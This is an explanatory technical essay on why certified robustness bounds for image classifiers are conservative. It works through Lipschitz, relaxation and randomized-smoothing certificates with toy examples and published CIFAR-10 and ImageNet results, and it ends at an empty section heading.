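# Why certified robustness bounds are conservative, and whether latent data structure can tighten them

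## What does a robustness certificate prove, and in what sense can it be too small?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier changes its answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery to two groups that published independently in 2013 and 2014. Researchers have since proposed many defences, which stronger attacks have often defeated. Robustness certificates are meant to end this cycle by proving that no change to an input within a stated set alters the classifier's prediction. Such a proof also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

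Certificates usually cover much smaller changes than the classifier seems to withstand under attack. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) call the bounds "overly conservative" and attribute this to the methods' inability to exploit structure in the data. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) had already noted in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that almost all certified defences make no use of such structure. A certificate can be small for three different reasons, and whether using the structure would help depends on which one applies.

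### Radii and accuracies

A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The ℓ₂ norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to an image can alter every pixel value, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The set of changed inputs that a guarantee covers is called the perturbation set, and it is usually a ball containing all inputs within a given distance of the original input x. In two dimensions, the ℓ₂ ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square.

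The true robust radius of a classifier f at an input x is the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes:

r*(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

Computing r* exactly is impractical for large networks (the underlying decision problem is NP-complete for common architectures), so certification methods prove a lower bound on it, called the certified radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three main families of methods: formal verification of the network's arithmetic, networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity, and randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Attacks give upper bounds on r*. If an attack finds an input at distance d that changes the prediction, then r* is at most d.

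Robust accuracy over a whole test set can be bounded from both sides in the same way. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly after the strongest attacks tried. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255, 69.9 percent of the test images are certified and 76.1 percent survive AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. At 108/255 the figures are 40.4 and 62.6 percent, so about 22 percent of the images are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

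*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) measures a similar gap in radii. For models that predict a quantity rather than a class, the certified radii were on average 3.4 times smaller than those found by numerical optimization. The paper also states that true robustness in classification often exceeds the certified bound by a factor of two or more. Such comparisons can overstate how loose a proof is, because a search may miss the nearest failure.

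The simplest certificates combine two quantities. The margin is the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. The Lipschitz constant L of the scores is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs; a local Lipschitz constant holds only within a stated region and may be much smaller. A change of ℓ₂ length r moves the vector of scores by at most L·r, and hence the gap between any two scores by at most √2·L·r. The prediction cannot flip until this reaches the margin, which gives

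certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

A large margin therefore does not by itself make a network robust. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. A network built to have L = 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Three reasons for a small certificate

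Suppose one class of data lies at (1, 0) in the plane and the other at (−1, 0), and we measure changes in ℓ₂. The rule sign(x₁), which we call the upright rule, classifies a point by which side of the vertical axis it is on. Its true robust radius is 1 at both points. No rule that classifies both points correctly can have a larger radius at both, because they are 2 apart.

The tilted rule, sign(x₁ + 10x₂), also classifies both points correctly. Its score at (1, 0) is 1, and the score changes by up to √(1² + 10²) = √101 ≈ 10.05 per unit of distance. The true radius is therefore 1/√101, about 0.0995. A step almost straight down, to roughly (0.990, −0.099), reaches the boundary.

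Adding up the weights of the tilted rule gives a crude Lipschitz bound of 1 + 10 = 11. (With a single signed score, the size of the score is the margin and the √2 drops out.) The certified radius is therefore 1/11, about 0.091, but a change along x₁ alone must reach length 1 before the prediction flips.

The drop from 0.0995 to 0.091 comes from a loose proof, one that certifies a radius smaller than the classifier's true radius. The loss here is about 9 percent, and computing √101 instead of 11 removes it. Looseness also depends on the norm. The sum of the weights gives the exact radius in ℓ∞, where an attacker may move both coordinates by the full amount at once, but it gives too small a radius in ℓ₂.

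No proof can certify a radius above 0.0995 for the tilted rule, so the only way to get a larger one is to use a different classifier. The drop from 1 to 0.0995 comes from the classifier's fragility, meaning that its true radius is far below what another accurate classifier reaches on the same data. There is some evidence that real image classifiers are fragile in this sense. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, whereas robustness experiments normally use a radius of 0.031, about 8/255. They also proved that if all classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is accurate and has a robust radius of r at every data point. That classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, as the upright rule does in the two-point example.

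That result shows only that such a classifier exists, and learning one from limited data can still be hard. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which one tiny coordinate determines the label. The large coordinates also determine it, but through a rule so irregular that learning it takes a number of examples exponential in the dimension. A learning algorithm that relies on the tiny coordinate reaches perfect accuracy but almost no robustness, even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. A milder version of this appears in CIFAR-10, where directions that carry only a tiny amount of the images' variance are enough for accurate, non-robust classification.

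The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) points out that when a verifier fails on an input, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) shows how far a network's actual robustness can exceed what a verifier can prove. It compares two networks of the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, one on adversarial examples and the other specifically so that proofs would succeed.

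| Training | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| For certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The "about 0%" rests on ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. That is a small sample, since a verifier able to settle a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. Even so, looseness probably accounts for most of the 42-point gap in that row. For the network trained for certification, certified accuracy is less than one point below accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could add almost nothing. The classifier itself keeps certified accuracy near 36 percent. Making the proof tight lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under attack by 5 points.

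Melis and colleagues list 40.39 percent as the highest certified accuracy for any method at this radius. Brau and colleagues report a best accuracy under attack of 74 percent for CIFAR-10. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from loose proofs and how much from fragile classifiers, because the 74 percent is not certified.

In the example, a change along x₁ alone must reach length 1 to alter the rule's answer. Suppose x₂ is a sensor that no attacker can touch and that never drifts. Then the bound of 0.0995 is true and tight, but it doesn't measure the changes that can occur. The tilted rule keeps its answer across an entire half-plane, but a disc around (1, 0) can extend only to the half-plane's nearest edge, whichever direction that edge lies in. The disc is a mismatched perturbation set, meaning that its shape does not fit the changes one wants to guard against.

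Mismatch can also make a certificate too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ₂ change of 19. Adding random noise of the same ℓ₂ length to the original left the bird in place. They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 percent for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.4. They altered digits within that limit to make people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 60 percent of the images altered by an automated method and on 12 percent of those altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but the classifier kept its old answer after the right answer had changed, and a larger certified ball would have made this problem worse.

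### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier is wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is useless even though it earns a certificate everywhere.

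They also conclude, more practically, that an input may already have been attacked when the certificate is computed. In the two-point example, if someone moves (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0), the upright rule gives the wrong class with a sound certificate of radius 0.5. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because it is measured on unaltered inputs with known labels, which a deployed system does not have.

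A certificate also doesn't cover anything outside its perturbation set. Rotating an image by a few degrees greatly changes many pixel values without changing anything that matters to a person, so Cullen and colleagues think rotations and shifts are unlikely to fall within the usual ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ balls.

A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that issues it. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42 percent of a digit test set at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

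### Where the data can enter

A certificate is defined for an input, a classifier and a perturbation set, so it does not depend on the data distribution. If photographs of cats became ten times as common, every existing certificate would still hold. The true robust radius does not depend on the distribution either, so no knowledge of the data will raise the tilted rule's ℓ₂ radius at (1, 0) above 0.0995.

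Randomized smoothing certificates hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent. That confidence reflects the random noise the method draws and doesn't depend on how likely the input was.

So a method that claims to get better certificates from the structure of the data must use that structure somewhere else, possibly in the choice of classifier. Someone who knows that the two classes differ only in x₁ will pick the upright rule, and the radius grows tenfold. Emmanouilidis and colleagues do something similar for images. They start with a pretrained encoder, a network that maps each image to a shorter vector in what is called the latent space. In that space they fit a Gaussian density to each class, with its own mean and spread, and build the classifier from these densities. The result is an ordinary certificate for that classifier. It holds even if the classes are not Gaussian,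 provided that the bound on how far the encoder stretches distances is correct. A bad fit reduces accuracy, the radius, or both.

The data can also enter through a claim about averages. Both Pal and colleagues and Emmanouilidis and colleagues work with the robust risk,

R(f, ε) = P( some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y ),

where the probability runs over inputs x and labels y drawn from the data distribution. This quantity does depend on the data. Move nearly all of the points in the example out to (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and the tilted rule's certified accuracy at radius 0.4 jumps from zero to nearly 100 percent, since 5/11 is about 0.45. The certificate at (1, 0) is still 0.091. Theorems about robust risk can show that a good classifier exists, or that certified accuracy on new data will be close to some figure, but they settle nothing about the particular input in front of the classifier.

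The last possibility is to let the data determine the perturbation set. For data near low-dimensional subspaces, Pal and colleagues certify polyhedral regions whose shape depends on selected training points. These regions include some perturbations larger than those randomized smoothing can certify. The half-plane of the tilted rule is the simplest region of this type. Comparing such gains with ordinary radii requires care because "radius 1 along x₁" and "radius 0.0995 in every direction" both correctly describe the same rule at the same point, but the larger radius does not protect against someone who can alter x₂.

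## Why do relaxation and Lipschitz methods underestimate robustness?

Exact verification of a large network usually takes too long, so certification methods compute an upper bound on how much the network's output can change within the perturbation set. If that bound is too small to allow a different answer, the network is certified robust on that set. Relaxation methods bound each unit's output, while Lipschitz methods bound how far each layer can stretch distances. With both methods, small overestimates at each layer can compound into a large overestimate at the last one.

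### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the relaxation method that requires the least computation. It starts with a range for each input coordinate, uses these to compute a range for each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the class scores. It suits ℓ∞ perturbations because an ℓ∞ ball is described exactly by one range per coordinate.

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −ε and ε, and a small network with two layers:

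h₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = x₁ − x₂,  output = h₁ + h₂.

Both h₁ and h₂ range from −2ε to 2ε. IBP adds the two ranges and bounds the output between −4ε and 4ε. But h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which stays between −2ε and 2ε. h₁ reaches its maximum only when x₂ = ε, and h₂ only when x₂ = −ε, so no input maximizes both. IBP misses this because it keeps only the two ranges and so treats h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently.

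If the predicted class is the sign of 1 + output, the true robust radius at the origin is 1/2, but IBP certifies only 1/4. The error grows with depth. After ten layers that each compute the sum and difference of their two inputs, the true ranges have grown 32-fold and the IBP ranges 1,024-fold.

### Linear relaxation

One remedy is to bound each unit with formulas instead of fixed ranges. Linear relaxation methods bound each unit above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, then substitute backwards until the bounds depend only on the inputs. In the example, this turns h₁ + h₂ into (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which gives the exact range.

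Substitution alone is not enough for real networks, because they are not linear. Many of them pass each unit through a ReLU, which replaces h by max(h, 0). If the range of h lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is still linear there. If the range runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU has a kink inside it and the unit is called unstable. The usual upper bound is then the straight line between the two endpoints of the graph:

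max(h, 0) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l).

The lower bound differs between methods. In the notation of *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), DeepZ uses a line through the origin parallel to the upper bound. CROWN uses the constant 0 when the negative part of the range is longer and h itself when the positive part is longer.

If we apply a ReLU to h₁ and h₂ before adding them, each has l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so each upper line is h/2 + ε. The two lines sum to x₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. IBP still gives 4ε, and the true maximum is 2ε, so linear relaxation removes half of the excess. The rest comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU's kink at h = 0, where the line gives ε and the ReLU gives 0.

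### The cost of an exact answer

A verifier can remove the remaining slack by solving a separate problem for each combination of signs of h₁ and h₂. The network is linear once both signs are fixed, so the four problems are easy, and the largest answer is 2ε. With k unstable units, there can be 2ᵏ combinations. Branch-and-bound verifiers use a relaxation to rule out whole groups of combinations at once, but their running time is still exponential in the worst case.

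No known method avoids this, because exact verification is NP-complete, a result that Brau and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues. It is NP-complete because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b" is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). A network can therefore evaluate any logical formula, with some extra units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always determine whether some input makes the output positive could also determine whether some assignment makes the formula true, which was the first problem shown to be NP-complete.

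The limit matters in practice. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to 600 seconds per image on networks trained on adversarial examples. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, it certified none of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, although about 42 percent of the test set survived AutoAttack. At 2/255, it certified 1.2 percent, while 73 percent survived the attack. This is much firmer evidence that the proofs are loose than the ten images Melis and colleagues tried.

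### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz certificate gives an ℓ₂ radius equal to the margin divided by √2·L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, so overestimating L by a factor of ten makes the certified radius ten times too small. For a single linear layer, L is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any vector. The simplest upper bound on L for a whole network is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants.

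Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the layer constants is 2 × 2 = 4. After ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million while the true constant is still 1. The product equals the true constant only when some direction is stretched by the maximum amount at every layer.

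The sum-and-difference layer from the interval example doesn't have this problem. It stretches every direction by √2, and the output layer h₁ + h₂ also has constant √2. Their product is 2, which is exactly the constant of 2x₁, so the Lipschitz bound is tight for this network even though the interval bound is loose. Dividing the first layer by √2 makes it orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths. When orthogonal layers are stacked, the product of their constants is 1, which is also the true constant of the stack. 1-Lipschitz networks are based on this idea.

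Sharper estimates of L would not make an ordinary network robust. In the example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so even a perfect proof could not certify a larger radius. The 1-Lipschitz network gets a larger radius on the same image from a margin of only about 0.34. Certifying a radius above 0.07 in this case therefore requires training a different network.

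One simple way to train a network under this constraint is to penalize non-orthogonal weights, but this only gets the weights close to orthogonal. Most methods instead use a formula that turns any matrix of free parameters into an orthogonal one, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. The formula has to run throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses an optimizer that moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. It also proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means the convolution merely shifts the image. It therefore replaces convolutions with a shift of some of the features by one position, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. These changes made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters, when most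 earlier certified networks of this type had at most 32 million.

1-Lipschitz networks tend to fit the data less well than ordinary networks. The gap between two class scores can change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the network has to separate the classes gradually. In practice such networks have often underfitted even small datasets, although Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. LipNeXt reaches 85.0 percent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images without extra data. On the much larger ImageNet, it reaches 57.0 percent when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0 percent when trained for a radius of 1. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet. Standard transformers cannot be used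 with this method because their attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Even a 1-Lipschitz network can have a loose certificate. The certified radius is exact only if the score gap shrinks at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the boundary. If it shrinks more slowly, the boundary is farther away than the certified radius.

### Training networks to suit the proof

For each training image, certified training computes the worst class scores that the relaxation allows within the perturbation set, then adjusts the network's weights to improve them. One would expect a tighter relaxation to give better results, since it penalizes the network less for failures that cannot happen.

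Jovanović and colleagues found instead that training with a tighter relaxation can give lower certified accuracy. They trained the same network on handwritten digits with several relaxations, for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Training with IBP gave a certified accuracy of 86.8 percent. CROWN gave 70.2 percent and DeepZ 69.8 percent, although both were far tighter than IBP on an ordinarily trained network. They also proved that with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse. One relaxation they tested is strictly tighter than IBP but reached only 83.7 percent, so the lower accuracy must come from the optimization.

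They trace it to two problems with the training loss that IBP does not have. First, the loss has jumps with CROWN. Its lower bound switches from 0 to h when the positive part of the range becomes longer than the negative part, so a tiny change in a weight can move the bound by a large amount that the gradient does not predict. Second, the loss can be too sensitive to the weights. Backward substitution can make the bound depend on them in a strongly non-linear way, and then the gradient poorly predicts the effect of even a moderate step.

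IBP training also changes the network so that its interval bounds become tight. Melis and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues showing that this happens with IBP but not with other training methods. In the toy example, IBP would penalize the weights on x₂ even though x₂ has no effect on the output. This penalty presumably discourages useful cancellations as well as harmless ones, which would help to explain the low accuracy of IBP-trained networks.

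Current methods therefore use IBP more sparingly. They mix the loss on an attacked image, which is a lower bound on the worst case, with the IBP loss, which is an upper bound:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (IBP loss).

The mixed loss does not guarantee robustness, so a branch-and-bound verifier checks the trained network. Lowering α raises accuracy on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but falls sharply once the network becomes too hard to verify.

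The two distillation methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained on adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues train the student to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. De Palma trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues reach 65.08 percent certified accuracy, compared with 55.99 percent for pure IBP. At 8/255 the improvement is much smaller, from 35.28 to 35.84 percent. It isn't clear which form of distillation is better. De Palma reports 64.4 percent at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues got 59.8 percent when they ran De Palma's method in their own code, and they say a different teacher or more tuning might close part of the gap.

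### The gap in 2026

The table lists leading results for deterministic certificates, which hold with certainty. Three of them use generated data, meaning extra training images produced by a diffusion model. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports the result for SortNet, a network built to be 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞.

| Data and perturbation set | Method | Unaltered images | Certified |
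|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet, generated data | 54.75% | 41.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Distillation (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated data | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 108/255 | LipNeXt, generated data | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Distillation (De Palma) | 28.62% | 14.12% |

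*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figure for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 74 percent, measured with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Bunzel's survey of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists 75.28 percent at the same radius. SortNet's 41.78 percent is about 33 points lower than these figures.

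These figures aren't comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7 percent, so they don't show that certificates have overtaken attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each by 8/255 produces an ℓ₂ change of about 1.74, which is about twelve times LipNeXt's certified radius of 36/255.

At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the gap is at least 10 points, since a network that withstands attacks at 8/255 also withstands smaller ones. For ℓ₂, the 20 models on RobustBench average 76.4 percent accuracy under attacks of radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8 percent at 108/255, or about 0.42. The models scored higher even though the attacks could make larger changes than the certificate covers, so the ℓ₂ gap near this radius is at least 20 points.

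There is no fair comparison for ImageNet, because the 30 RobustBench models average 46.7 percent accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 4/255, while the certified results use ℓ₂, a smaller ℓ∞ radius or smaller images. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.1 percent certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 1, almost twice LipNeXt's figure, for a network that combines Lipschitz limits with random noise. Because of that noise, the guarantee belongs with randomized smoothing, which has its own limits on the radius. The paper's table also lists larger radii for some older noise-based methods than the stated noise level would normally allow, so the 41.1 percent figure needs confirmation.

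How much of the ℓ∞ gap is due to loose proofs? The networks of Melis and colleagues allow a rough breakdown at 8/255, starting from the 74 percent of Bartoldson and colleagues and ending at the student's certified 35.84 percent:

- About 32 points separate the 74 percent from the teacher's 42 percent under attack. The teacher is a seven-layer network, while Bartoldson and colleagues used a far larger one and 300 million generated images. No certificate is involved in either figure.
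- About 5 points separate the teacher from the student under attack. This is the cost of training for certification.
- Less than 1 point separates the student's accuracy under attack from its certified accuracy. Only this part is a loose proof for the network that was actually certified.

This accounting attributes nearly all of the gap to the models, which understates the harm that loose proofs do. The student is easy to verify because of its training. The verifier failed on the teachers and would probably also fail on the 74 percent network, which is much larger. A proof method that worked on such networks could raise certified accuracy a lot without any change to the classifier. Nobody knows how much, because 74 percent is only an upper bound on that network's true robust accuracy.

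In ℓ₂, more of the gap comes directly from the proof, or from attacks that miss failures. Lai and colleagues found a 22-point difference at a radius of 108/255 within a single 1-Lipschitz network.

### More training data

Larger datasets help certified training considerably. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255. The gain must flatten eventually, and it did flatten in their experiments on handwritten digits.

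Generated images give some of the same benefit. Altstidl and colleagues trained on a mix of 70 percent generated and 30 percent real images, using a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. In one SortNet configuration, certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 rose from 36.50 to 41.78 percent. The best earlier result without generated data was 40.39 percent, so the improvement over prior work was only 1.39 percentage points. Going from 5 million to 10 million generated images made little difference. The gains were largest for models with a wide gap between training and test accuracy, which suggests that the extra images mainly reduce overfitting.

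The effect on LipNeXt was larger. For the version with 256 million parameters, generated data raised certified accuracy from 73.2 to 79.2 percent at 36/255, and from 43.3 to 54.9 percent at 108/255. Without generated data, making the network bigger improved accuracy on unaltered images but reduced certified accuracy.

It is a little surprising that this works, because the generator was trained only on photographs that could also have been used to train the classifier. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on hard cases. Training on generated images alone gave worse results than mixing them with real ones. Adding generated images to the training set is already a way to get larger certificates from a model of the data, since it changes the trained classifier while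 leaving the proof the same.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their adversarially trained networks and predict that accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 will plateau near 90 percent, even with more data and computing power. They estimate that matching human performance, also about 90 percent, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. In a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that about 10 percent of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. For those images the perturbation set is mismatched because it allows changes that alter the correct label, so a classifier that kept its answer would be wrong.

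## Why does randomized smoothing certify small radii?

Randomized smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer errors of relaxation and Lipschitz methods by treating the network as a black box. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels many noisy copies of an input, and the most common label wins the vote. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the base classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues used the method to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, but their bound was loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that can be certified from the vote alone.

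### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p be a lower bound on the top class's share of the votes over all possible noise, and suppose p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every change of ℓ₂ length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

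To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ. The noisy copies now centre on x + δ, so some copies become more likely and others less. We know that the base classifier errs on at most 1 percent of the copies around x, but not which ones. The worst case is that the errors sit wherever the shift raises the probability most. For a copy at x + z, the new probability density divided by the old one is

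exp( δ·z/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z reaches in the direction of δ. The worst errors therefore fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat wall perpendicular to δ. Noise crosses the wall with probability 1 − p, which puts the wall at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the top class's share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This falls to one half exactly when the attacker reaches the wall, 1.16 away in the example.

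No method can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier might be that half-space. When the base classifier is linear, it is that half-space, so the certificate is exact. Smoothing certifies the tilted rule at (1, 0) for its true radius of 0.0995, whereas the crude Lipschitz bound gave 0.091. But smoothing a linear rule produces the same rule, so it doesn't make the rule more robust.

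In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 fresh ones to bound its share, accepting a 0.1 percent risk that the resulting radius is too large. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Brau and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass. Its certificate also holds with certainty.

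Predicting without certifying takes much less computation. A vote of 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, though the procedure abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than R, which can leave the vote nearly tied. A small sample will then often produce no answer, even though the certificate is valid.

### One number for a whole classifier

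The half-space is an extreme case, and other classifiers with the same vote share can be far more robust. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, and the same σ = 0.5, the length of the noise varies little from about 27.7. Suppose the base classifier errs only when the noise is longer than 28.5, which happens 1 percent of the time. The vote share is 0.99, so the certified radius is 1.16 as before, but the true radius is about 6.8. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any shift the attacker picks, so the shift hardly changes a noisy copy's distance from the original image. The attacker therefore needs a large shift to push half of the copies past 28.5.

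Real networks lie between these cases. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier on images it had correctly classified and certified. They found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17 percent of the images, and within twice the radius for 53 percent. For about half of the images, a perfect proof would therefore not have doubled the radius. For the rest, we don't know how much larger the radius could be, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

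### Sampling puts a ceiling on the radius

The radius would be infinite if p were 1, but a finite sample is never enough to establish that. If all n votes agree, the best lower bound on p at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n). With 100,000 votes and 99.9 percent confidence, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The same limit applies to a classifier that returns the same class for every input, even though its true radius is infinite.

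Buying more votes helps very little:

| Unanimous votes | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

The ceiling matters mostly for the easiest images. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to one class, sampling error lowers the radius at σ = 0.5 only from 1.16 to about 1.145. A smoothed classifier's certified accuracy therefore falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at the ceiling, where many images may still be robust.

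### Noise destroys accuracy before the radius grows

Increasing σ raises the ceiling, but the radius doubles with σ only if the vote share stays the same, and noisier images are harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 in the running example lowers the vote share from 99 to 88 percent, the radius stays at about 1.16, and any further loss of votes makes it smaller than before.

The base classifier has to be trained on noisy images, since it would otherwise never have seen anything like the copies it votes on. Even so, Cohen and colleagues found a steep trade-off on ImageNet:

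| ℓ₂ radius | Best σ | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

(They also list 19 percent at radius 2 with σ = 0.5. That looks like a slip, because 100,000 votes cannot certify more than about 1.9 at that noise level. The figure presumably belongs to σ = 1.)

A radius of 1 is small for an image. It allows an attacker to change one value by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. These radii are small compared with the changes people tolerate, but not compared with those from other certificates. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4 percent of ImageNet images with certainty, while this smoothed classifier from 2019 certified 37 percent of a 500-image sample with high confidence.

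Randomized smoothing certifies small radii partly because it adds equal noise in every direction. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The noise first obscures the low-variance directions that Prach and Lampert found sufficient for classifying CIFAR-10, while high-variance directions could tolerate much more. Some methods fit the shape of the noise to the data, which also changes the shape of the certified region. Others use a generative model to remove the noise before classifying each noisy image.

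### Why high dimension hurts ℓ∞ certificates most

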